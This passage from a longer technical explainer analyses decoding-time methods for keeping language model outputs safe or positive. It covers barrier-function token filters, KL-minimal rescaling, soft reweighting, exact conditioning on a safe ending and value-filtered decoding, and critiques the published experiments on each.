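M is also the probability that a token drawn from the base model passes the filter. A decoder that draws a token from P, checks it, and draws again after each failure samples from the same distribution Q* over the whole vocabulary. The filter rejects the model's first draw with probability 1 − M, which in the example is 10% for γ = 0 and 95% for γ = 1.

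The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. KL(P‖Q) would be infinite if the filter removed even one token, because P still gives that token some probability, so it could not be used to compare hard filters.

The proof covers only single steps, and making the smallest change at every step need not produce the smallest change over a whole text. The KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered distributions of texts is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step. At 0.105 per token, the total for a 30-token text is 3.2, slightly more than for the single forced choice at γ = 1 above.

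Suppose the model begins a text with "Well" or "But", each with probability 0.5, and both pass the filter. The allowed mass at the next step is 0.9 after "Well" and 0.1 after "But". The filter leaves the first choice unchanged, so the KL divergence from the model is zero at the first step and 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.20 on average at the second. A decoder that wrote "Well" 90% of the time would have a divergence of 0.37 at the first step and 0.33 on average at the second, or 0.69 in total. Choosing "Well" more often for this reason would require a forecast of the allowed mass after each word, which the token filter lacks unless the score itself contains one.

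Miyaoka and Inoue mention that one could require the drawn token to satisfy the barrier condition only with some probability δ below 1. The best distribution then scales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to δ and those of the disallowed tokens to sum to 1 − δ. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 in the five-token example, the KL divergence from the original distribution falls from 0.693 to 0.495. Relaxing the requirement badly weakens the guarantee for this modest reduction. If every step has a 5% chance of drawing a disallowed token, 79% of 30-token texts will contain at least one, and the induction that proves forward invariance fails at the first.

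### One opening, a hundred texts

The minimality result shows how best to enforce a given condition, but not which γ to choose or why limiting the decline should be better than a plain blocklist. Miyaoka and Inoue argue that the limit helps because some tokens give a text "a dubious tone" without immediately making it undesirable. A blocklist lets these tokens through as long as the score stays at zero or above.

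Miyaoka and Inoue first tested this in 2024 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the sentiment score described above. Every text began with "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", an opening likely to lead to bad news. They generated 100 texts of up to 30 new tokens and counted the tokens that each filter discarded.

| Filter | γ = 1 − α | Disallowed tokens per text | Per generated token |
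|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Blocklist (α = 1) | 0 | 209.79 | 7.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.2 | 137.90 | 4.6 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.7 | 161.59 | 5.4 |

The last column assumes that every text ran to the full 30 tokens. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that the barrier filter reaches the same goal with fewer interventions than a blocklist.

For any one prefix with a score of zero or more, the blocklist (γ = 0) discards the fewest tokens, since every token that passes a stricter γ also passes γ = 0. The stricter filters' lower counts must therefore come from the prefixes they lead to. A blocklist lets the score drop to just above zero in one step, and from there a large share of ordinary next words would make it negative. A stricter filter rejects some words early to keep the score higher, where fewer words would make it negative, and so it rejects fewer words later.

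Miyaoka and Inoue's plots are consistent with this. With the blocklist, the selected tokens often left the score near zero. Their plots of how often each score occurred during generation show two clusters, both without a filter and with the blocklist. With α = 0.8 one cluster dominated, and with α = 0.3 only one remained.

One of the blocklist's texts shows how a text with a score near zero can read. It describes the reader's research as a small piece of a big piece of work and ends by remarking that the world is too great and "your work is too tiny". Miyaoka and Inoue count all texts from the blocklist and the barrier filters as positive, and this one was positive by the classifier's score, although few researchers would find it encouraging.

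However, one opening is weak evidence for a general claim. Its last word makes a turn for the worse likely right away, which gives an unusual advantage to a filter that resists an early fall. The paper also reports only averages, not how much the counts varied among the 100 texts.

### More openings and more values of γ

Miyaoka and Inoue's Japanese-language paper *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* ("Add-on LLM alignment", 2025) tested the filter on 100 openings instead of one. Each opening was the first five tokens of a randomly chosen Reddit post, and the model continued it once with the filter at γ = 0.4 and once without. The score ended negative for 65% of the unfiltered texts and none of the filtered ones. From the opening "So, you're pretty", the unfiltered model called the reader a complete failure, while the filtered one wrote "pretty darn good at this whole software thing".

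These openings did not all need a positive score, and one of them, "The idea with most quality", hardly reads as praise. Some texts therefore probably began outside the safe set, where the barrier condition only requires the score to rise toward zero. At γ = 0.4, a text that starts at −0.8 must be above −0.01 after five tokens, and after 30 tokens the condition allows only a negligible shortfall.

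The researchers had GPT-4 grade how natural each text was, telling it to look for normal conversational phrases, a coherent sequence of ideas and a suitable vocabulary. On the reported scale of 0 to 1, the texts averaged 0.62 without the filter (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.59 with it (standard deviation 0.21). If the filter made the texts less natural, the effect was too small for this experiment to detect.

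The November 2025 paper has the fullest comparison. The work appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology* in March 2026, according to Keio University's *Avoiding AI Blunders* (2026). Miyaoka and Inoue again took the first five tokens of Reddit posts, but this time they selected 50 openings that scored positive but that the unfiltered model had continued into a non-positive text. This selection makes the task harder than average and makes the unfiltered model look worse than it would on ordinary openings. They tested six values of γ, with K = 30 and up to 30 new tokens, and had another language model, GPT-5-mini, grade the texts for naturalness and positiveness.

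| Filter | Disallowed tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Generation took about 0.14 seconds per token for every γ up to 0.8 and 0.548 seconds for γ = 1, compared with 0.114 seconds without a filter.

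The filters required each text to keep a classifier score of zero or more from its first new token to its last, so the classifier counted every filtered text as positive. GPT-5-mini, a judge independent of that classifier, also rated the texts from all the filters as more positive than unfiltered ones, but those with γ between 0 and 0.8 averaged only 0.35 to 0.39 out of 1.

### Does limiting the decline help?

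Miyaoka and Inoue interpret the table as showing that γ adjusts the trade-off between positive content and light intervention. They recommend setting γ strictly between 0 and 1 rather than at 1, which they describe as equivalent to a blocklist. That description is the notation error mentioned earlier.

The slip changes the conclusion. The blocklist is the row for γ = 0, and γ = 1 is the strictest possible limit on the decline. The blocklist's results are hard to tell apart from those in the four rows below it, and it had the second-highest naturalness of all the filters and the third-highest positiveness. If γ = 1 were the blocklist, the table would instead show that limiting the decline avoids thousands of interventions and some very strange text.

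None of the three measures rises or falls steadily as γ goes from 0 to 0.8. Naturalness falls, rises and falls again within a range of 0.037. Chance alone could explain differences of this size, judging by the standard deviations in the Japanese-language paper. If scores for single texts have a standard deviation of about 0.2, an average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different judges. Positiveness varies by 0.035, which could also be chance if its grades are about as scattered.

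In the 2024 experiment, γ = 0.2 led to fewer disallowed tokens than the blocklist. It did so again in 2025, with 299 against 368, but at γ = 0.4 the count was 469. The filter may lead to fewer disallowed tokens than a blocklist for some values of γ and some openings, but the larger experiment does not establish this.

Only γ = 1 gives clearly different results, in positiveness and in the number of disallowed tokens. Its naturalness grade is practically the same as at γ = 0.8, but Miyaoka and Inoue's sample text for γ = 1 is plainly unnatural. Soon after "I agree with you on almost every point", it turns into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

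A likely reason is that γ = 1 forbids any fall in the score. Common words like "of" and "the" have no sentiment but still move the classifier's score slightly up or down. At a score of 0.8, γ = 1 rules out a token that lowers the score by just 0.001, while γ = 0.8 allows a fall of up to 0.16. The score also cannot exceed 1, so a text that already scores high has little room to rise, and few continuations, such as cheerful hashtags, are still allowed.

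The values of γ up to 0.8 may look alike because they all let the score fall a long way over the length of a text. The barrier condition limits how far the score can fall at each token, and these limits compound. At γ = 0.8, the score can halve in just over three tokens, and after 30 tokens the floor is about a thousandth of the starting score. To preserve half of the score, γ would have to be 0.977 over 30 tokens and 0.998 over 300. The experiment tested no values between 0.8 and 1, so it missed the range in which the limit would still constrain the score near the end of the text.

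A simpler way to keep texts away from the boundary is to require the score to stay at or above a fixed positive minimum. Singh and colleagues do this in their continuous-time model, objecting that ordinary barrier filters limit how fast the score approaches the threshold but not how close it gets. The equivalent token filter is a blocklist with a higher threshold, which keeps a token if h(x ⊕ t) ≥ ε for some positive ε. In the five-token example, ε = 0.2 allows tokens 2, 3 and 5, the same three as γ = 0.5.

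The two rules differ after token 2, when the score is 0.30. The rule with γ = 0.5 then allows the next score to fall to 0.15 and the one after that to 0.075, while the raised threshold stays at 0.2. A good test of whether the rate of decline matters would compare the two rules at settings that give the same KL divergence. Comparing γ = 0.4 with a blocklist with its threshold at zero cannot separate the benefit of a slower decline from that of a stricter filter.

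### Counting disallowed tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue measure how strongly a filter intervenes by the number of tokens it disallows. This is a poor measure because it gives every token the same weight. Rejecting the most likely token, at 40%, counts the same as rejecting the 300th most likely, which the model would almost never have chosen. In the five-token example, increasing γ from 0 to 0.5 raises the count from one to two, but the KL divergence rises more than sixfold. In a real vocabulary, a filter could discard a thousand rare tokens with a combined probability of 1%, and the KL divergence would be only 0.01.

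The count also depends on K, even when the rule is equally strict. With γ = 0.5 and K = 2, the program in the example rejects token 1, keeps tokens 2 and 3, and stops, so the count is one. With K = 3, it also rejects token 4 and keeps token 5, so the count is two.

In the 2025 results, the count of disallowed tokens does not agree with the researchers' other indicator of light intervention, the naturalness of the text. The setting with the lowest count, γ = 0.2, had one of the lower naturalness grades. The γ = 0.4 setting had the highest grade of any filter, although it disallowed 170 more tokens per text than γ = 0.2.

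Text quality can suffer when the filter discards very many tokens. At γ = 1 the program discarded about 350 tokens for each one it wrote, so on average it checked about 380 tokens to find 30 that passed. Tokens that far down the list are usually poor continuations, and rescaling can make them likely. If the 30 survivors have a combined base probability of 0.02, rescaling raises the probability of a token from 0.001 to 0.05.

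The allowed mass M measures this directly. Averaging −ln M over the steps gives the KL divergence per token, and averaging 1 − M gives the share of steps at which the filter blocks the token the model would have sampled. Neither needs extra classifier runs, because when the loop stops, the program already has the total probability of the tokens it kept and of those it rejected. M lies between the kept total and 1 minus the rejected total. This range should be narrow under a mild filter, since the 30 kept tokens usually hold most of the probability. Unlike the counts, these figures would also be comparable across models and values of K.

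### Combining several barriers

An operator will often want more than one property at once. A tutoring service, for example, might want text that is positive, easy to read and on topic. Miyaoka and Inoue describe a model that already writes positive text and must now also make it easy for children to understand. Retraining would mean starting again with both goals, but with filters the operator can add a readability score h₂ and leave the positivity score h₁ as it is. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka used the token filter to keep Llama 3 on a given subject, and report that it worked both in neutral conditions and when the setting pushed the text off topic.

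A token must then satisfy the barrier condition for every score, so the allowed set is the intersection of the separate allowed sets. Each score can have its own γ. The same minimality proof applies, with M as the mass of the intersection.

Miyaoka and Inoue suggest connecting the filters in series. If each filter checks the whole vocabulary, only the tokens that all of them allow remain, whatever the order, because each filter only sets some probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. If each filter stops at K tokens, the order can matter. With K = 30, the first filter passes on only 30 tokens, and the next may reject most of them even though tokens further down the list would have satisfied both. Checking all the conditions in step 3 of a single loop is safer.

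The effects of separate filters on the token distribution don't simply add up. In the five-token example with γ = 0.5, the positivity filter allows tokens 2, 3 and 5, which have a total probability of 0.50. Suppose that the readability filter allows tokens 1, 3 and 4, which have a total probability of 0.70. Measured as the negative natural log of the allowed probability, the filters' separate effects are 0.69 and 0.36. Only token 3 passes both filters, and its probability is 0.20, so their combined effect is 1.61, about 1.5 times the sum of the separate effects.

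In general, the filters together allow a probability mass of at least 1 minus the sum of the masses each one forbids. Two filters that each allow 95% of the mass leave at least 90%, and five leave at least 75%. For strict filters the bound can reach zero, and then the intersection can be empty. If the readability filter in the example also rejected token 3, each filter would still allow some tokens, but no token would pass both. So even if h₁ and h₂ are each control barrier functions, the pair may fail the existence requirement.

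A less restrictive alternative is to merge the two scores by taking the smaller, h(x) = min(h₁(x), h₂(x)). The safe set is the same, since the smaller score is nonnegative only if both are, but the barrier condition limits only how fast the minimum declines. If h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, separate conditions require the next scores to be at least 0.25 and 0.05, while the merged condition requires both to be at least 0.05. A token that takes both scores to 0.06 passes the merged filter but fails the separate condition on h₁. Merging therefore allows at least as many tokens from any safe prefix, but it lets the higher score fall in one step to the bound set by the lower one.

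## Removing tokens compared with reweighting them

The token filter gives some tokens a probability of zero. Most earlier methods of steering a model during decoding use soft reweighting, which makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely without removing any. Both approaches change the base distribution as little as possible while meeting a safety condition, but the filter applies that condition to every token the decoder might draw, whereas soft reweighting applies it only to the tokens' average score.

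### From a strict condition to an average one

The hard filter minimises KL(Q‖P) under the requirement that a token drawn from Q satisfies the barrier condition with probability one. Suppose that the next score has to satisfy it only on average:

Σ Q(t)·h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ·h(x), summed over all tokens t.

Einbinder and colleagues solve the version of this problem in which the average of V must be at least c, and their derivation works for any score. It uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn constraints into extra terms of the function to minimise:

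L = Σ Q(t)·ln(Q(t)/P(t)) + μ·(Σ Q(t) − 1) + λ·(γ·h(x) − Σ Q(t)·h(x ⊕ t)).

The term with μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term with λ, which cannot be negative, penalises an average score below the floor. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(t) is zero:

ln(Q(t)/P(t)) + 1 + μ − λ·h(x ⊕ t) = 0.

Solving for Q(t) gives

Q(t) = P(t)·exp(λ·h(x ⊕ t))/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In practice a decoder can simply add λ·h to each token's logit. Because the KL divergence is strictly convex in Q, there is only one minimum.

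If the base distribution already meets the average condition, λ is zero and the distribution doesn't change. Otherwise, λ is the positive number at which the average score equals γ·h(x). There is only one such number because the average rises with λ.

In the five-token example, the current score is 0.5, so γ = 0.5 sets the floor at 0.25. The base average is 0.215, slightly below the floor, and λ = 0.84 is enough to raise it to the floor. The last column of the table uses a larger λ, chosen to give the same average score as the hard filter.

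| Token | Next score | Base | Hard filter | Soft, λ = 0.84 | Soft, λ = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.209 |
| Average next score | | 0.215 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.693 | 0.015 | 0.40 |

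With λ = 0.84, token 4 still has a probability of 7% even though it would make the score negative. Token 1, which also fails the barrier condition, has a probability of 36%. The decoder therefore draws a failing token 43% of the time, compared with 50% without intervention, so the distribution changes very little.

The comparison is fairer at λ = 4.9, where reweighting has the same average score as the hard filter. Its KL divergence is then 0.40, compared with 0.69 for the filter, but it still draws a failing token 15% of the time. For the same average score, reweighting never has a larger KL divergence than the filter, because it gives the distribution closest to the model's original one among all those with that average, including the filter's.

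The hard filter is a limiting case of reweighting. If the score is 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every other token, its average is the probability of drawing an allowed token. Requiring this probability to be at least δ gives the relaxed filter that Miyaoka and Inoue mention. In the five-token example, δ = 0.95 requires λ = 2.9. As δ approaches 1, λ grows without limit and the probability of the disallowed tokens approaches zero.

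If the score is V − c, the base model meets the average condition at every safe prefix, for any γ from 0 to 1, because V(x) is the average of V one token later under the base distribution. The correct λ is therefore zero until V has already fallen below c. Practical methods avoid this delay by using the same positive λ at every step, so they also alter the distribution when the prefix is safe.

### Conditioning on a safe ending

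An operator could also ask what the model would have written, given that the text turned out safe. The slow way to find out is rejection sampling, in which the model writes complete texts and the operator discards the unsafe ones until a safe one appears. Bayes' rule gives the same result token by token:

P(t | x, safe) = P(t | x)·P(safe | x ⊕ t)/P(safe | x) = P(t | x)·V(x ⊕ t)/V(x).

These probabilities sum to 1 because V(x) is the weighted average of the values V(x ⊕ t). When they are multiplied over a whole text, each V in a numerator cancels with the same V in the next denominator, so the text's original probability is multiplied by V(finished text)/V(prompt). V is 1 for a safe finished text and 0 for an unsafe one, so the decoder never produces an unsafe text and multiplies the probability of every safe text by the same number, 1/V(prompt).

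The proof that rescaling is the smallest possible change applies here too, with whole texts in place of tokens and V(prompt) in place of the allowed mass M. The KL divergence of exact conditioning from the original model is −ln V(prompt), the lowest possible for any decoder that always ends safely. For a prompt with V = 0.84, this is 0.17 for the entire response. Exact conditioning is a hard filter on complete texts, but at each step it works as soft reweighting, with ln V as the score and λ = 1.

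From the prefix in the earlier example, the model has an 80% chance of choosing a token with V = 0.95 and a 20% chance of choosing one with V = 0.40.

| Rule | Probability of the riskier token | Average V after the step | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.200 | 0.840 | 0 |
| Average condition, c = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.840 | 0 |
| Reweighting by exp(V), λ = 1 | 0.126 | 0.881 | 0.019 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.095 | 0.898 | 0.041 |
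| Hard filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.223 |

The average V is the chance of a safe ending if the unmodified model wrote the rest, but exact conditioning keeps reweighting tokens at later steps. It can therefore give the riskier token a probability of almost 10% and still end safely every time. This requires V to be exact. If a classifier assigns 0.05 to a continuation that is certain to end badly, the decoder will sometimes choose it.

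### Why filtering each step gives different texts

Setting the probabilities of disallowed tokens to zero and rescaling the rest is exact conditioning for one token, but repeating it at every step is not exact conditioning for a whole text. In the earlier example, the filter left the openings "Well" and "But" at 50% each, whereas exact conditioning would choose "Well" 90% of the time.

*AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on generating code that obeys formal rules, gives the general formula for the filtered probability of a text that passes the filter at every step: its original probability divided by the product of the allowed probability masses at each step. If two acceptable texts have equal probability under the original model, the one along which the filter removed more probability is therefore more likely after filtering.

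*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has an example with strings of five binary digits. A model gives all strings the same probability, and a grammar permits 17 of them. Only one permitted string, 00000, starts with 0. A decoder that only removes forbidden digits starts with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so it writes 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17. Bayes' rule corrects this by weighting each digit's probability by V, the probability that the model will then complete a permitted string. V is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1.

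A two-token example in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the distortion can be even larger. To put it in terms of safety, suppose that a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often. Every text that starts with "Sorry" ends safely, but only 1% of those that start with "Sure" do. A filter that removes a token only when it makes harm unavoidable leaves "Sure" at 50% and then forces the model into one of the rare safe continuations. Exact conditioning on safety would lower the probability of "Sure" to about 1%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder committing to a prefix even when its most likely continuations are errors.

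A filter on V avoids the worst of this because V already contains a forecast. With c = 0.5, it removes "Sure" at the start. It still does not reproduce the exact distribution, because it treats tokens with V = 0.51 and V = 0.99 alike and removes a token with V = 0.49.

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that the missing factor, the probability of a valid continuation, is intractable to compute exactly even for formal grammars. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) approximate it by training a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, then using the simpler model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid text. They combine this with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly duplicates the promising ones and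 drops the others. As the number of parallel texts grows, the results approach exact conditioning. Their estimates rely on a complete formal description of the valid texts. No such description exists for harmful language, so V has to come from a trained classifier.

### Earlier reweighting methods

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) built a decoder directly on the Bayes formula. It trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a desired property, and multiplied the base probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's output. In one test, the language model GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The unmodified model succeeded with none of the 154 openings, a fine-tuned version with 21%, and FUDGE with 44%. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" after the seventh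 syllable, which left the tenth for "clear". Scoring only the text so far would have given no reason to choose "pretty" over other words.

The lines became less fluent by automatic measures, and more than half still failed. Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot fully guarantee the property, because the classifier only approximates the true probability and the decoder considers only 200 tokens. They add that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant could strengthen the effect, but that the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

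In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) draw tokens in proportion to P(t)·exp(λ·V(x ⊕ t)), where V is the value function. They define V more generally, as the expected reward of the finished text, and this reward can also measure qualities such as length. They prove that, at each step, their rule maximises λ times the expected gain in V, minus the KL divergence. This is the same Lagrange problem as before, with a fixed multiplier λ instead of a fixed floor.

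Multiplying each token's probability by exp(λ·V(x ⊕ t)) is optimal for a single step but not for a whole text. If a safe text earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe text 0, and the penalty applies to the KL divergence over the entire response, the correct factor is 1 + (e^λ − 1)·V(x ⊕ t). As λ grows, this factor becomes proportional to V, and the decoder approaches exact conditioning on safety. With exp(λ·V), a growing λ instead concentrates all probability on the token with the highest V, even if its lead is negligible.

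In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, reweighting single tokens worked well for making replies longer but did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues improved these much more when they sampled several blocks of up to 32 tokens and kept the block with the highest V. Reweighting single tokens probably did worse because their estimate of V was weak. It scored the better of two complete replies higher in 63% of test cases, compared with 71% for the reward model it was trained on. Such an estimate may be good enough to rank whole phrases but too noisy to rank candidates that differ by a single token.

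Miyaoka and Inoue compared this best-of-K method with the version of their own filter that checks three-token blocks. With K = 2, 30% of the best-of-K texts ended non-positive, and none of the filtered ones did. With K = 5, neither method produced non-positive texts, and the filtered ones scored slightly higher for naturalness (0.727 against 0.701). But K means different things in the two methods, because best-of-K chooses from K blocks of any quality, whereas the filter keeps sampling until K blocks have passed. In the pseudocode, the filter also samples blocks from the model and then chooses among them according to their probability under the same model. This counts the probability twice and favours common phrases, which could account for some of the difference in naturalness.

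Other methods replace V with a reward model trained to rate complete responses. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds w times the reward to the language model's output for each of the likeliest tokens and takes the token with the highest total. If that output is a logit, the version that samples at temperature 1 instead is soft reweighting with λ = w. The version that always takes the highest total raised the average reward by about 20% over ordinary greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model that guided it. In a separate comparison by GPT-4, ARGS won or tied 64% of the time. When w was too large, the text became less coherent and even the reward fell, possibly because the decoder favored immediate gains.

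*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only to compare complete texts may assign arbitrary rewards to unfinished ones, because the training constrains only the scores of complete texts.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, a method that aims to avoid scoring text that stops mid-thought. The model generates a segment until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens where a new phrase begins. A reward model then scores the text including the new segment. If the reward r reaches a threshold τ, CARDS keeps the segment. Otherwise, it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β) and generates another if the segment is rejected. With β = 0.1, a segment has a 61% chance of acceptance if the reward is 0.05 below τ and a 5% chance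 if it is 0.3 below. As β approaches zero, CARDS becomes a hard filter. Even with a larger β, it acts like a hard filter above the threshold, accepting every segment regardless of how far the reward exceeds τ.

Li and colleagues report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier methods and that the rewards of segments correlate strongly with those of full responses. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation when it scored the first third of responses longer than 128 tokens, even when the scored text ended at a natural break. CARDS may therefore work better for short answers than for long ones.

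### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues returned to hard filtering with the rule V ≥ c, which is the case γ = 0. Their decoder draws a token from the base model and draws again if the token breaks this rule. They argue that reweighting changes many responses that would have been safe without it, and that every unnecessary change risks harming helpfulness, style and coherence.

They prove that, with the true V, filtering never lowers the expected safety of a response. The proof works backwards from the end of the text:

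1. Once the text is complete, there is nothing left to filter, so the filtered and unfiltered models have the same V.
2. One token earlier, the filter removes only tokens with V below c. Removing the lowest values from an average cannot lower it, so the filtered model has at least as high a chance of a safe ending.
3. At each earlier prefix, the same removal raises the average or leaves it unchanged, and the filtering still to come can only add to the gain.

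In the two-token example, removal raises the chance of a safe ending from 0.84 to 0.95, before counting any benefit from later steps. The theorem assumes that at least one token passes at every step. A corollary is that the chance of a safe ending is at least c from every prefix the filter reaches, which is a modest guarantee when c = 0.5.

The theorem is no reason to prefer filtering to reweighting, because the same induction works for any rule that multiplies each token's probability by a factor that never falls as V rises. These rules include reweighting by exp(λ·V) for any positive λ, exact conditioning, and hard filters with γ above zero.

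### Which rule suffers more from errors in V

The case for the filter depends more on how it behaves when V is only an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues assume each token's estimated V is wrong by at most η and calculate how far this error could shift the next-token distribution. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens.

For reweighting, the shift is at most tanh(λη/2), whatever the tokens' values are. With η = 0.1, this bound is 0.10 for λ = 2 and 0.46 for λ = 10. For the filter, the shift depends on how much probability is on tokens whose values are within η of the threshold, because an error of at most η cannot change whether any other token passes. If the tokens have values V = 0.95 and V = 0.40 and the threshold is 0.5, any error below 0.1 leaves the filter's output unchanged.

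The result reverses when the values lie close to the threshold. Suppose two equally likely tokens have V = 0.55 and V = 0.45. With the true values and c = 0.5, the filter always chooses the safer token. If each estimate is off by 0.1 in the wrong direction, the filter always chooses the riskier token, so the probability of choosing the safer one falls from 1 to 0. With reweighting at λ = 2, the same errors lower that probability by only 0.10.

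The paper also gives a condition under which the filter yields a higher average true V for the next token than reweighting does, even when errors push every value towards the threshold and possibly past it. In simulations with 50 tokens, the filter's average was higher in all ten configurations, by 0.04 to 0.24. The difference was smallest when most of the probability was near the threshold.

These simulations favour the filter even before any errors are added. The paper sets λ so that the average estimated V under reweighting equals c, whereas the filter requires every token to reach c and therefore has a higher average. With uniformly distributed values and c = 0.65, the filter leads by about 0.18 without error, and adversarial errors of 0.2 reduce the lead to 0.11. The filter also changes the distribution far more in this case, with a KL divergence of 1.02 compared with 0.13 for reweighting.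 A test of robustness would need to give both rules the same KL divergence.

### Experiments with value filtering

Einbinder and colleagues tested three base models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on the three datasets that had supplied the training prompts for V. They compared their filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS at several strengths, with 500 prompts for each setting. All four methods used the same estimate of V. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge safety and helpfulness, and a separate network to measure how similar in meaning each response was to the base model's.

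The filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's on every dataset. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better, but it had no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF.

This comparison did not test the other methods at their best. It applied controlled decoding and CARDS to single tokens, although the original papers got their best results with blocks or segments. It implemented ARGS by adding w·V to the token's probability, whereas other work, such as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), describes ARGS as adding the reward to the logits. This choice can change which token scores higher. With w = 1, a token with probability 0.01 and V = 0.99 beats one with probability 0.50 and V = 0.45 if V is added to the probabilities, but loses by a wide margin if V is added to the logits.

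The similarity measure also favors the filter, because the response is identical to the original when the filter accepts the base model's first draw at every step. A decoder that draws afresh would usually write a different text even if it sampled from the same distribution. Part of the measured similarity therefore comes from reusing the same random draws. A user who wants the original answer whenever it was safe will value this, but the measured similarity is weak evidence of how far each method moves the distribution.

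A target α, the largest share of safe responses that the filter may alter, determines the threshold c. The judge rated 84% of the base model's responses to HH-RLHF harmless. With α = 0.05 the figure was 83%, so the filter made no measurable difference. The figure rose to about 90% with α = 0.25 and 94% with α = 0.45. The 10-point gain thus required letting the filter alter up to 45% of safe responses.

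Filtering could also make individual responses worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and discussed the history of the name instead, while the filtered model began to describe what they are made of. The theorem shows that filtering with the true V cannot lower the average, but this guarantee doesn't cover individual responses, and with an estimated V the average could fall too.

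In a final test, the researchers added random noise to the estimate of V at every step, at four strengths, and also ran the test without noise. The filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. The table shows the results without noise and with the strongest noise, whose standard deviation was twice that of the estimate along a response.

| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, strongest noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, strongest noise |
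|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was already ahead on all three datasets before the researchers added any noise, so the count of 14 does not measure robustness by itself. With noise, the filter lost six percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF, while controlled decoding lost none. On BeaverTails, the filter lost three points and controlled decoding lost one and a half. The standard errors are about two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

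Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. At that strength, a token with V = 1 gains only a factor of 1.22 over one with V = 0, although this effect can accumulate over a long response. The test shows that a fairly strict filter remained useful with a very noisy score, but not that filtering tolerates noise better than reweighting of equal strength.

### When reweighting is the better choice

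Reweighting has the clearest advantage when many tokens have values near the threshold. For the two equally likely tokens with V = 0.55 and V = 0.45, the filter removes half of the model's probability to raise the average V from 0.50 to 0.55, at a KL divergence of 0.69. A small error in V can turn that gain into a loss. Reweighting with λ = 2 keeps both tokens available at a KL divergence of 0.005. It raises the average V by only half a percentage point, but the largest possible gain is only five points.

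Reweighting also suits goals that are a matter of degree, such as a warmer tone or a shorter answer, where no particular score separates acceptable from unacceptable text. Even when the score judges only the text so far, reweighting can still produce "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", because it makes "clumsy" less likely without ruling it out.

Reweighting leaves unsafe tokens with some probability, which is a problem when the model could output a password or a working weapon recipe. A single token can complete the harmful output, and a small chance at each step adds up over a long response. A filter that removes unsafe tokens is more suitable in these cases, especially if the classifier separates safe from unsafe continuations by a wide margin.

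An operator can also combine removal with reweighting. Minimising the KL divergence under both a strict and an average condition gives each token that passes the strict condition a weight of P(t)·exp(λ·h(x ⊕ t)) and every other token a weight of zero. In the five-token example, a strict condition with γ = 0 leaves four tokens with an average score of 0.26. This already meets the average condition for γ = 0.5, so λ is zero and the KL divergence stays at 0.105.

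## When no token is allowed

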